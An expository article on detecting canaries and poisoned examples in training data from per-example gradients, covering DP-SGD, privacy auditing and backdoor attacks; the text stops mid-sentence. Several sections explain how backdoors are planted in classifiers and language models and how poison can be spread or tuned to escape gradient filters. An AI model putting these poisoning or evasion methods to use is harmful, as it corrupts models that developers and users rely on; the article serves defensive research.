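# Detecting canary and poisoned training examples from their gradients

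## Canaries, poisoned data and per-example gradients

Gradient-based detection methods are used to find examples that someone has deliberately planted in a machine-learning model's training data. As a by-product, training can produce a gradient for each example, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. A planted example may call for an unusually large or odd change. Planted examples include canaries, which a tester adds to see whether the trained model reveals their presence, and poisoned examples, which an attacker adds to change the model's behaviour. The remaining examples, which come from the real source or real users, are genuine data.

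### One step of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's output on an example lies from the correct output, and training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The per-example gradient is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the parameters: a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. At each step the procedure draws a random batch of m examples, averages their gradients g₁ to gₘ, and moves the parameters θ a short way in the opposite direction:

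θ_new = θ_old − η · (1/m) · (g₁ + … + gₘ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the move.

Suppose a model with a single parameter w predicts y as wx, the loss is half the squared error, and w is currently 1. The gradient on an example is then (wx − y)x. Let three ordinary examples have gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and let a fourth, with x = 2 and y = 0, have a gradient of 4. The average is 1.1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w from 1 to 0.89. Without the fourth example, the average would be 0.13 and w would only move to 0.987. The fourth example caused nearly all of the movement, but the average doesn't show this, because four examples with gradients near 1.1 would have moved w just as far. Detecting planted examples from their gradients therefore requires computing each gradient separately, which ordinary training doesn't need to do.

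### Canaries

A model's developer, or someone checking the developer's work, usually plants canaries to test whether the model will memorise private text and repeat it to strangers. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. When they entered the sentence up to "078-", the model's most likely continuation was the rest of the number. They had stopped training when the model did best on unseen text, so excessive training does not explain the leak.

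For a finer measurement, they planted "The random number is 281265017" and compared the probability of that sentence under the trained model with the probability of the same sentence containing every other possible number. The planted number ranked first, about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Because the digits were random, nothing else in the data could have favoured them, so the model must have memorised them. Google used the method on Smart Compose, its sentence-completion tool for email. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses this design. It plants four-digit codes in synthetic email-rewriting data and ranks the true code against all the alternatives, which can reveal slight memorisation even in a model that never prints the code.

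Canaries can also be images. In *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022), the canary is a training image with a 5×5-pixel letter "A" near its top-left corner. The letter represents a private detail that careless data cleaning missed, such as a name on a photographed identity card. Other image canaries are blank or mislabelled.

### Poisoned data

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack, which NIST calls "availability poisoning", makes the model worse overall. An early example was an attack on spam filters. The attacker sends junk mail padded with long runs of words from legitimate messages, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks ordinary mail until its owner stops using it.

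A targeted attack changes a model's predictions on a few inputs the attacker chooses. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled image until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches its representation of the target image. After training on the altered image, the network gives the target the altered image's label.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned examples and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The first such attack, BadNets (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The resulting classifier handled clean images normally but assigned any image with the patch to that class. Backdoors also work on language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained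 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset. Davies and Gal (2025), in a summary under the same title, put the number as low as 250, although the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much data as the smallest. This makes detection harder, because the poisoned share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows.

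A canary image with an "A" in the corner and a poisoned image with a BadNets patch in the corner are nearly the same, though they differ in purpose and usually in label and number of copies. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used this overlap by planting backdoor examples as canaries. If a few poisoned points visibly change the trained model, then the training algorithm allows individual points a lot of influence, which a privacy guarantee is supposed to limit.

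### Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference means guessing from a trained model whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the example and guesses "yes" if the loss is below a threshold. This works because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. The guess alone can be damaging. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

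Differential privacy puts a ceiling on how well any such attack can do. Let A be a randomised training algorithm, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let E be any set of possible outcomes of training. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every E,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, including one example does not change the distribution of trained models. If ε = 1, an outcome with a probability of 1% without the example can have a probability of at most about 2.7% plus δ with it. δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee given by ε alone fails. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping δ below one divided by the number of examples.

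An algorithm's theoretical privacy bound is the value of ε that someone has proved for it. Ignoring δ, Jagielski and colleagues give exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)) as the highest accuracy an attacker can reach in telling D from D′. This is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2, but over 99.99% for ε = 10, where the guarantee offers almost no protection. Practitioners still use large values because small ones reduce the accuracy of the results. The 2020 US census release, for example, had an ε of 19.61, according to NIST. It therefore matters in practice whether real leakage comes close to the bound.

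### DP-SGD

The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues made practical for deep learning. It changes the ordinary training step as follows.

1. **Sampling.** Each example enters the batch at random, with a fixed probability.
2. **Clipping.** The procedure computes each per-example gradient g and its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a bound C, it shrinks the gradient until the norm equals C. In symbols, g becomes g · min(1, C/‖g‖₂).
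3. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds to every entry a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
4. **Update.** It divides by the batch size and moves the parameters as usual.

Take the four gradients from before, with C = 1. The gradient of 4 shrinks to 1, the others stay as they are, and the average falls from 1.1 to 0.35. With σ = 1 the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is also the most that any single example can now contribute. That match is deliberate. No one can say in advance how large a gradient might be, so without clipping no fixed amount of noise would be sure to mask it. The clipping has to come before the averaging, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses, since a cap on the average would not cap anyone's share of it. (Clipping also blunts many poisoning attacks.)

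Each training step leaks a little information about the training examples, and privacy accounting adds up the leaks to give an upper bound, ε, on the total. A tighter proof gives a smaller ε for the same training. For one setting with 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues proved ε ≈ 1.26, where the best earlier method gave 9.34.

Computing per-example gradients is the slowest part of DP-SGD, according to *How to DP-fy ML*. A trainer who already runs DP-SGD can reuse those gradients to look for planted examples with a gradient filter, a rule that removes the examples with the most extreme gradient scores.

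### How an audit works

A privacy proof gives an upper bound on leakage, while an audit estimates a lower bound by attacking real models and calculating how large ε must be to explain the attack's success rate. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for an outsider, in which the auditor trains many models on a dataset D and the same number on D plus a canary, then records each model's loss on the canary. Models trained on the canary tend to have lower loss on it, so the auditor picks a threshold and guesses "canary present" for every model whose loss falls below it.

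Two error rates come out of this. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the canary for which the auditor guesses "present". The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of models trained with it for which the auditor guesses "absent". Now let E in the definition of differential privacy be the event that the auditor guesses "present". Its probability is 1 − FNR with the canary and FPR without it, so the inequality becomes 1 − FNR ≤ exp(ε) · FPR + δ, and therefore

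ε ≥ log((1 − FNR − δ)/FPR)

The right-hand side is the audited privacy loss. Suppose an auditor trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without it, the same scale as in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). Suppose also that the threshold correctly flags 120 of the models trained with the canary and wrongly flags 10 of those trained without it. Then FNR is 0.4, FPR is 0.05, and with a negligible δ the estimate is log(0.6/0.05) = log 12, or about 2.5.

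That figure doesn't account for chance, so a careful auditor replaces both error rates with the upper ends of their confidence intervals, normally computed by the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for counts of this kind. At 95% confidence overall, FNR could be as high as 0.47 and FPR as high as 0.09, which lowers the estimate to about 1.8. The correction also limits the ε an auditor can certify, even with a perfect attack. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that the limit is 4.54 at 99% confidence after 500 trials on each side without a mistake. To report larger values from a few hundred models, auditors assume that the error rates follow a particular curve and extrapolate along it. Modi and colleagues also do this, but warn that such shortcuts can inflate the estimate and are sometimes not formally correct.

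An audit can prove only a lower bound on how much an algorithm leaks, because a better canary or attack may later reveal more. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited image classifiers with a theoretical ε of 10. They obtained 6.48 on the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, well above earlier audits of the same kind. Their main change was to start training from parameters chosen to increase leakage. If an audited privacy loss exceeds the theoretical bound and statistical chance doesn't explain it, either the proof or the code is wrong; auditors have found real bugs this way.

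### What the auditor may plant and see

How much an audit finds depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to do. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes six increasingly powerful adversaries, from one who can only query the finished model to one who controls gradients and the whole dataset.

An input-space canary is an actual input, such as a sentence or an image, whose gradient is computed from the model as usual. For a gradient-space canary, the auditor inserts a gradient directly into the training step, with no input. Nasr and colleagues use a gradient that is zero everywhere except in one entry, which they set to the clipping bound C. This gradient has the largest norm that clipping allows and hardly overlaps with the genuine gradients, so it is about as easy to detect in the update as a gradient can be. Real people's records may never produce such a gradient, but the DP-SGD privacy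 proofs still cover it because they rely only on the bound on its norm.

The second distinction is between an auditor who sees only the final model (the "hidden state" setting) and one who sees the checkpoint after every step. An auditor with only the final model gets one observation per training run. With every checkpoint and a gradient-space canary, Nasr and colleagues measured how far each update pointed along the canary gradient. This gave them thousands of observations from a single run, and they matched the theoretical bound using two runs.

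Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, tested whether hiding the checkpoints makes training more private, using gradients fixed before training began. When they inserted the crafted gradient at every step, the audit of the final model alone still reached the theoretical bound, so hiding the checkpoints added no privacy. When they inserted it only at some steps, a gap remained in some regimes, which they take as strong evidence that hiding the checkpoints does help there. For an ordinary company releasing a finished model, the realistic case is an input-space canary and access to only the final model. Modi and colleagues point out that a trainer can often enforce these limits by computing the gradients in-house and not publishing checkpoints.

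### Trainer, auditor and attacker

A trainer wants a detector to remove planted examples without removing genuine data or making the model less accurate. Aggressive filtering risks both, because a rare genuine example can look as unusual as a planted one. Modi and colleagues propose that trainers try to reduce the audited privacy loss as well as the theoretical bound.

An auditor needs the canary to stay in the training data. If a filter removes the canary before the model memorises it, the audited privacy loss falls towards zero, but the auditor has learned only that the filter catches that canary. The auditor would need a separate test to find out whether the genuine examples still in the dataset leak any less.

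An auditor looks for the example that leaves the strongest possible trace in the model, because a strong trace gives a tight estimate. An attacker wants the poison to escape detection and needs only enough influence to install the behaviour. The attacker can spread the poison over a few hundred unremarkable documents, and may be able to test them against a copy of the detector first. NIST describes the resulting trade-off between an attack's success and its detectability, and notes that cleaning the training data works best when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of it. Even a filter with a perfect record on blank images and random digits may never have been tested on an example designed to be hard to detect.

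## What a gradient score measures

In a classifier, an example's gradient norm depends on how wrong the model's prediction is and on how large the example's internal features are. This relationship is exact for the last layer, where its formula explains much of what gradient scores can and cannot detect.

### The gradient at the last layer

The earlier layers of a classifier turn the input into a list of numbers h, its features. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights W, which gives one raw score per class, z = Wh. The softmax function then turns the K raw scores into probabilities:

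pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

If the example's label is class k, the usual loss is −log p_k, which equals log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_k. Its derivative with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ for every class except the labelled one, where it is p_k − 1. If y is a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, all K derivatives together are p − y. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only through zᵢ, where it multiplies the feature hⱼ, so its own derivative is (pᵢ − yᵢ)hⱼ. As a matrix, with hᵀ for h written as a row, this is

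∇_W L = (p − y)hᵀ

The squared entries of this matrix add up to the sum of the (pᵢ − yᵢ)² times the sum of the hⱼ², and therefore

‖∇_W L‖₂ = ‖p − y‖₂ · ‖h‖₂

Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, derive the same formula but use it to choose which unlabelled examples to label. They also prove that an input's gradient norm is smallest when its label is the one the model gives the highest probability.

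The prediction error ‖p − y‖ lies between 1 − p_k and √2 times that amount, so it is close to zero when the model is confident in the label and never exceeds √2. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) argues that the final layer accounts for most of the variation in gradient norm between examples, because standard initialisation and normalisation keep the other layers' contributions similar across examples.

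### Before and after memorisation

Suppose a three-class model receives an image whose features have norm 5. The table gives the loss and the last-layer gradient norm when the label is correct, when someone has changed it to class 2, and after the model has memorised the wrong label.

| Example | Prediction p | Label | Loss | ‖p − y‖ | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
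| Wrong label, not yet memorised | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 2 | 4.61 | 1.39 | 6.97 |
| Wrong label, memorised | (0.04, 0.95, 0.01) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.32 |

Before memorisation, the mislabelled image has a gradient 57 times as large as its correctly labelled twin. Afterwards the ratio is below 3, and many genuine examples will have larger gradients than the mislabelled image. For example, a correctly labelled image that the model recognises with 90% confidence, with the remaining probability split evenly between the other classes, has a gradient norm of about 0.61. A gradient filter therefore has to act while the model still misclassifies the planted example. Modi and colleagues likewise point out that removing a canary late achieves nothing, because the model has already memorised it.

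Under this formula, the score can barely rise once the model is confidently wrong about an example. If the probability of the label falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the gradient norm can only rise from 6.97 to 7.07. The ranking among confidently wrong examples therefore depends almost entirely on feature norm. A large feature norm can also make up for a small prediction error. A genuine image with an error of 0.3 and a feature norm of 25 would score 7.5, ahead of the mislabelled one.

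### GraNd and the failure at initialisation

The best-known use of gradient norms as per-example scores came from research on shrinking datasets. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced the GraNd score to identify, early in training, which examples a model doesn't need. The score is an example's gradient norm at a given point in training, averaged over several runs with different random starting parameters.

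The justification for scoring examples by gradient norm is a bound on how much one example can affect the others. Removing an example from a training step changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most the learning rate times the product of the two examples' gradient norms. An example with a small norm therefore has little influence at that step, but one with a large norm may also have little, because its gradient may point in a direction that doesn't affect the loss on other examples, or other gradients may cancel it.

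Paul and colleagues also defined EL2N, a score that takes less compute and is the average of ‖p − y‖ alone. It approximates GraNd well after a few epochs (passes through the data) if the gradients of the class scores are roughly perpendicular and similar in size. Using EL2N scores from early in training, they discarded the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 and slightly improved test accuracy.

In this line of work, the examples that a gradient filter would throw out first are mostly the ones to keep, except at the very top of the ranking. When networks were trained on 40% of CIFAR-10 at a time, chosen from different ranges of scores, the best range left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. After 10% of the labels were randomised, the best range left out more. The images at the top had wrong labels, odd camera angles or unusual backgrounds, or were unrepresentative in other ways. Scores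 from a single network also worked less well than averages over ten, and a filter that runs during training normally has only one network.

The original version of the paper made the more surprising claim that GraNd scores from randomly initialised networks, before any training, could pick training subsets that did significantly better than random ones. Kirsch (2023) could not reproduce this result in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*.

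The softmax formula suggests why GraNd at initialisation should have failed. An untrained network gives each of K classes a probability of roughly 1/K, so ‖p − y‖ is about √(1 − 1/K) whatever the label, or 0.95 with ten classes. The score therefore varies only with the other factor, which in a single-layer classifier is the norm of the input. A wrong label would not noticeably change such a score, and an all-zero image would have a weight gradient of zero. Kirsch found that this carries over to deep networks. In three separate implementations on CIFAR-10, the ranking by GraNd at initialisation closely followed the ranking by input norm, and discarding images by either ranking was no better than discarding them at random.

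The original result came from a bug in Flax, the software library used in the experiments. When the code requested the checkpoint from step 0, Flax treated the zero as if no step had been given and loaded the latest checkpoint instead. The scores labelled "initialisation" therefore came from networks that had already been trained. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but the authors did not know about it and had not rerun their experiments. The corrected version of the paper states that scores at initialisation do not perform well. The rest held up in Kirsch's experiments, where GraNd after 20 of 200 epochs gave useful rankings, much like EL2N.

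Later work mostly computes gradients on models that have had some training. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) tracked gradients while fine-tuning the language model LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 instruction-following examples. The gradients' directions changed substantially in the first steps and then settled quickly. The paper gives this as a reason to train the model briefly before scoring examples.

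In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model, remove the training examples whose gradients are outliers, and retrain. In one test, they trained a small network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, using 250 examples, 20 of them mislabelled. A threshold on the gradient's L2 norm correctly identified whether an example was mislabelled 98% of the time, compared with about 92% for flagging nothing. But removing the flagged examples and retraining reduced the model's accuracy from 90% to 87%. An isolation forest, which flags points that a few random cuts separate from the rest, was slightly less accurate at finding the wrong labels (96%) but raised the model's accuracy to 96%. The test set had only 100 points, so the three-point drop may be chance. Still, a method that is better at finding mislabelled examples does not necessarily improve the model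 more.

### Why a backdoor can have a small gradient

Attackers who plant a backdoor usually repeat the same trigger in many examples, which shortens the large-gradient phase. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) explains that the poisoned examples in a batch push the model in nearly the same direction because the trigger never changes, so N of them add up to about N times one push. A hundred gradients of norm 1 in a shared direction sum to a norm of 100, whereas a hundred in unrelated directions sum to a norm of about 10. The model can therefore learn the backdoor quickly even if no single poisoned example has an unusual gradient.

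In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly models learn poisoned examples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned examples. The loss on poisoned examples dropped faster in every case, and for six of the nine attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. A loss near zero means that p_k is near 1, which makes ‖p − y‖ and the last-layer gradient small. From then on, a filter that removes the examples with the largest gradients will remove clean images that still have a high loss and leave the poisoned ones. In clean-label attacks, where the attacker doesn't change the label, the gradient need not be large even at the start.

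A more conspicuous trigger can make poisoned examples harder for a gradient filter to detect. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear classifier trained on data in which an attacker has added a fixed pattern of strength α to some examples of one class and flipped their labels. Under the logistic loss, the gradient on an example is the input multiplied by a factor of size 1/(1 + exp(t)), where t is higher the more confidently the model predicts the example's label. That factor is 0.27 at t = 1 but 0.007 at t = 5. A stronger trigger makes the input larger, but it also raises t, which shrinks the factor faster than the input grows. As α grows, the gradient in the trigger's direction almost vanishes, and the weight that the classifier places on the trigger shrinks towards zero.

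The attack also becomes less effective, because the trigger has a fixed, modest strength at deployment and the classifier has learned to react only to a strong one. In their theory, attack success peaks at a finite α and then declines. They saw the same pattern in an 18-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the data poisoned by a 2×2-pixel patch.

Li and colleagues found that filtering out the examples with the lowest loss is also ineffective. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss even though the average for poisoned examples is low, and two of the attacks still work with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples left in the data. By about epoch 20, many clean examples also have a low loss.

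Their method widens the gap artificially by reversing the sign of an example's loss whenever it falls below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for its label), so that training pushes the loss back up. The losses of clean examples stay near this threshold, while those of poisoned examples still fall below it. The method sets aside the 1% of the data with the lowest loss as probable poison.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that the loss on poisoned training examples dropped fast in most cases, and faster with heavier poisoning. In some runs with BadNets patches, however, the loss on these examples was no lower than on clean ones, although the backdoor worked very well on test images. Selecting either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples can therefore miss a working backdoor.

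### Size, concentration and clipping

A gradient's L2 norm measures its overall size, and its L-infinity norm measures the size of its largest entry. Gradients with the same L2 norm can have different L-infinity norms. For example, a gradient with d entries and an L2 norm of 1 has an L-infinity norm of 1 if only one entry is non-zero, but 1/√d if all entries have the same size. These values differ by a factor of √d, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

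At the last layer, the L-infinity norm of the gradient is the largest absolute entry of p − y times the largest absolute feature value. The mislabelled image in the table has a feature norm of 5 and a gradient L2 norm of 6.97, regardless of how the feature norm is distributed. Its L-infinity norm is 4.95 if only one feature is nonzero, but 0.495 if a hundred features each have a value of 0.5. An input that strongly activates one or two internal features will therefore stand out under L-infinity even if its L2 norm is ordinary.

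The choice between the norms matters most in DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum norm C. With C = 1, gradients of norm 3 and norm 30 are both scaled down to norm 1, so a filter that ranks examples by clipped L2 norm scores them equally. Such ties can involve nearly the whole dataset. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) found that the best private language models came from a bound so small that it clipped almost every gradient throughout training. The clipping step already computes each gradient's original norm, so the trainer can avoid the problem by recording it.

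Ranking clipped gradients by L-infinity norm also breaks the ties, but for gradients that clipping has shrunk, this score measures only concentration, not original size. Clipping divides every entry of such a gradient by the same number, so its L-infinity norm afterwards is C times the ratio of its original L-infinity norm to its original L2 norm. Modi and colleagues use L-infinity as the default score in their filter.

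Kurtosis, one of several alternatives tested, measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. A gradient's kurtosis is the mean fourth power of its entries' deviations from their average, divided by the square of the mean squared deviation. It is about 3 when the entries are drawn from a normal distribution, about d when only one of the d entries is non-zero, and 1 when the entries are all the same size, half of them positive and half negative. Multiplying the gradient by a constant doesn't change its kurtosis, so clipping doesn't either.

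Cosine similarity measures how closely the direction of a gradient g matches a reference direction v. It is the dot product of g and v divided by the product of their norms, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Modi and colleagues take v to be the overall movement of the parameters since training began. Clipping doesn't affect this score. Two of their other scores also concern direction. One compares a gradient with a running history of earlier gradients, and the other measures how much a gradient's projections onto random directions vary.

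The prediction margin needs no gradient. It is the highest probability the model gives to any class other than the label, minus the probability it gives to the label, so a high value means that the model strongly favours another class. For the three cases in the table it is −0.97, 0.97 and −0.91. The margin falls as the model memorises an example, just as the norm does, but it doesn't include the size of the features, so a genuine image with large features and a confident, correct prediction still gets a low margin. Prediction entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, also leaves out the label. It is identical in the first two rows of the table, where only the label differs, so it would miss a canary that is unusual only in having a wrong label if the model confidently predicts another class.

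### Length and averaging in language models

A language model makes a prediction over all the tokens (words or word fragments) in its vocabulary at every position in a text. Each position has its own last-layer gradient, (p − y)hᵀ. The size of the gradient on the whole text depends on how the trainer combines these gradients.

Suppose a text has T tokens whose gradients all have norm a and point in unrelated directions. Their sum has a norm of about a√T, so summing gives longer texts higher scores, while averaging gives them lower scores because the average has a norm of about a/√T. Real token gradients are partly aligned, and the norm of their average falls more slowly than this. *In Good GRACEs* (2025), a study of how to choose the model that another model learns from, found that it fell roughly as 1/log T, a trend that would halve the norm between 20 and 500 tokens. The paper attributes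 the decline to longer texts having a larger share of tokens that contribute little to the gradient.

*LESS* (2024), which chooses fine-tuning data by comparing gradients, found that gradient norms were strongly negatively correlated with response length across its datasets, so a score that included the norm ranked short responses higher. Models trained on data selected with that score did markedly worse than models trained on data chosen by cosine similarity, which ignores the norm, and sometimes worse than those trained on a random selection. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* found the same negative correlation at every stage of its LLaMA2-7B run and normalised its gradients for that reason.

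If the trainer averages over tokens, a gradient filter ranks short genuine texts too high just because they are short, and ranks a planted code in a long document too low. Ten surprising tokens whose gradients sum to a norm of 50 contribute 2.5 to the average of a 20-token message but only 0.1 to that of a 500-token document. A fair comparison would compare each text with others of similar length, or score tokens separately.

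An example's gradient score also depends on how the trainer averages the loss over the batch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, contrasts two common methods. The first adds up the loss on every token in the batch and divides by the total number of tokens. The second averages within each text and then across texts. If a batch contains one text of 10 tokens and one of 90, the longer text has 90% of the weight under the first method and 50% under the second. Two trainers with the same model and data could therefore rank the same examples differently because they average the loss differently.

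Token frequency also affects gradient scores. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) analysed the last layer's gradient separately for each vocabulary token and showed that more frequent tokens have larger gradients early in training. A score taken early in training may therefore partly reflect how common an example's tokens are.

### Computing norms cheaply

Storing a separate gradient for every example would take a great deal of memory, since each is as large as the model, but the trainer can compute each gradient's L2 norm without storing the gradient. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) points out that the weight gradient of every linear layer, like that of the last layer, is a product of two vectors. If a is the layer's input on one example and e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output (the back-propagated error),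 then the gradient of the layer's weights is eaᵀ and its norm is ‖e‖ · ‖a‖. Ordinary training already computes a and e for each example in the batch. The trainer multiplies the two norms for each layer, squares the products, adds them up over the layers and takes the square root.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means summing about 2,000 squares per example instead of a million. Running the whole procedure separately for each example is far slower than you would expect from the operation count, because modern hardware is efficient only when it processes many examples together.

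In a language model, the same weights act at all T positions, so the layer's gradient is a sum, e₁a₁ᵀ + … + e_T a_Tᵀ, and the simple product no longer works. With two positions, the squared norm is

‖a₁‖²‖e₁‖² + ‖a₂‖²‖e₂‖² + 2(a₁ · a₂)(e₁ · e₂)

The last term measures how closely the gradients from the two positions align. If both positions have the same input and the same error, each of norm 1, the squared norm is 4, and leaving out the last term would give 2. With T positions, the squared norm has a term (aₜ · aᵤ)(eₜ · eᵤ) for every pair of positions t and u, so the trainer needs two T × T tables of dot products, one for the inputs and one for the errors.

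*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* introduced this calculation for private training and called it "ghost clipping" because it never forms the per-example gradients. A first backward pass through the network computes the norm of each example's gradient, ‖g‖. The trainer then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/‖g‖) and runs a second backward pass, which produces the sum of the clipped gradients. This method saves the most memory in the layer that represents the vocabulary. In GPT-2, an early language model, that layer's per-example gradients take up about 1.5 gigabytes for ten examples, and the paper reports that ghost clipping reduces this by a factor of at least 22.

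The advantage shrinks as texts get longer, because the tables grow with the square of T. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) notes that computing the full gradient is more efficient beyond some length. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two tables together contain more numbers than the gradient once a text exceeds about 2,900 tokens.

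The shortcut also works better for the L2 norm than for the scores that remain informative after clipping. With one position per example, the L-infinity norm of a layer's gradient is the largest absolute entry of e times the largest absolute entry of a. With many positions, it depends on how their contributions reinforce or cancel each other at each weight, which can't be recovered from the tables of dot products. A trainer who wants L-infinity or kurtosis for a language model therefore has to build the summed matrix, but only needs to hold one layer's matrix in memory at a time.

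## How canaries compare with genuine training data

A canary's gradient may be unusually large, point in an unusual direction, or be ordinary in both respects. A filter that ranks examples by gradient norm uses only size, while an auditor looking for traces of the canary relies mainly on direction. Most papers on canary design measure how much the trained model leaks and do not report gradient norms, so the last-layer formula is often the best way to estimate how large the gradients of those canaries would be.

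### Blank, mislabelled and adversarial images

Nasr and colleagues compared several image canaries on CIFAR-10 by their leakage. The simplest is a test image with a random wrong label. Its gradient is large until the model memorises it, and it pushes the last layer in nearly the opposite direction to genuine images that look like it. For the mislabelled image in the earlier table, p − y is (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) before memorisation. If a correctly labelled image has the same features and the model predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), its p − y is (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05), and the cosine similarity between the two last-layer gradients is −0.86.

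An adversarial image is an image altered slightly to fool the model, usually by nudging the pixels repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss. If this succeeds, the model confidently predicts a class other than the label, so the last-layer gradient resembles that of a mislabelled image in size and direction. But the alteration is tailored to the model's current parameters, and an auditor who can only add an image before training starts can't keep adjusting it as those parameters change. Nasr and colleagues left adversarial images out of the part of their study that covers such auditors.

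Blank images are harder to compare with genuine data. If every pixel is zero, the gradient of the first layer's weights is also zero, so part of a normal gradient is always missing. Later layers still receive nonzero inputs because each layer adds constants (biases) to its output. Their gradients are large only if the model assigns the label a low probability, and may be small if the label is the class the model predicts. This analysis applies to the white images that Nasr and colleagues used in some experiments only if preprocessing turns white pixels into zeros.

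When the auditor saw only the final model, blank and mislabelled images gave the strongest audits. Even so, the audited privacy loss was only about 1.6 for an image classifier with a theoretical ε of 8.

Nasr and colleagues also trained 2,000 models with clipping but no noise, half of them with the canary. Clipping every gradient to a norm of 0.1 still gave an audited loss of 23.4, and the highest value the audit could measure with that many models was 44.0. A canary therefore doesn't need a large gradient to be detectable. Clipping this tightly also shrinks the genuine gradients, so the canary's share of the update may hardly change.

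### Why orthogonality makes a canary detectable

Two gradients are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. Suppose a training step adds up n clipped genuine gradients, g₁ to gₙ, and a noise vector ξ, and the auditor knows the canary's clipped gradient c. To test for the canary, the auditor takes the dot product of c with the published sum. Without the canary, the result is

c · g₁ + … + c · gₙ + c · ξ

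The canary increases the score by c · c, which equals C² if the canary's gradient is at the clipping bound. If c is orthogonal to every genuine gradient, the first n terms are zero, so without the canary only the noise term remains, with a standard deviation of σC². After division by C², the score is centred on 0 without the canary and on 1 with it, and its standard deviation is σ in both cases, regardless of the number of genuine examples.

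Now suppose c is not orthogonal to the genuine gradients. Let C = 1, and let the step include 64 genuine gradients, each with a dot product with c of either 0.3 or −0.3, at random. The sum of these dot products varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √64 = 2.4, which is much larger than the canary's contribution of 1. With σ = 0.423, an auditor who guesses "present" whenever the score exceeds 0.5 would be wrong about 42% of the time. With an orthogonal canary of the same norm, the error rate would be about 12%.

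The length of the update would be useless for this test. In a network with 11 million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 1,400 at σ = 0.423. Adding a canary of length 1 at right angles to the rest of the update lengthens it by less than 0.001.

Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022), in *CANIFE*, turned this calculation into a recipe for federated learning, where each user's device computes an update from its own data and a server adds up the updates. A rogue user holds one example, the canary z, and adjusts it to minimise

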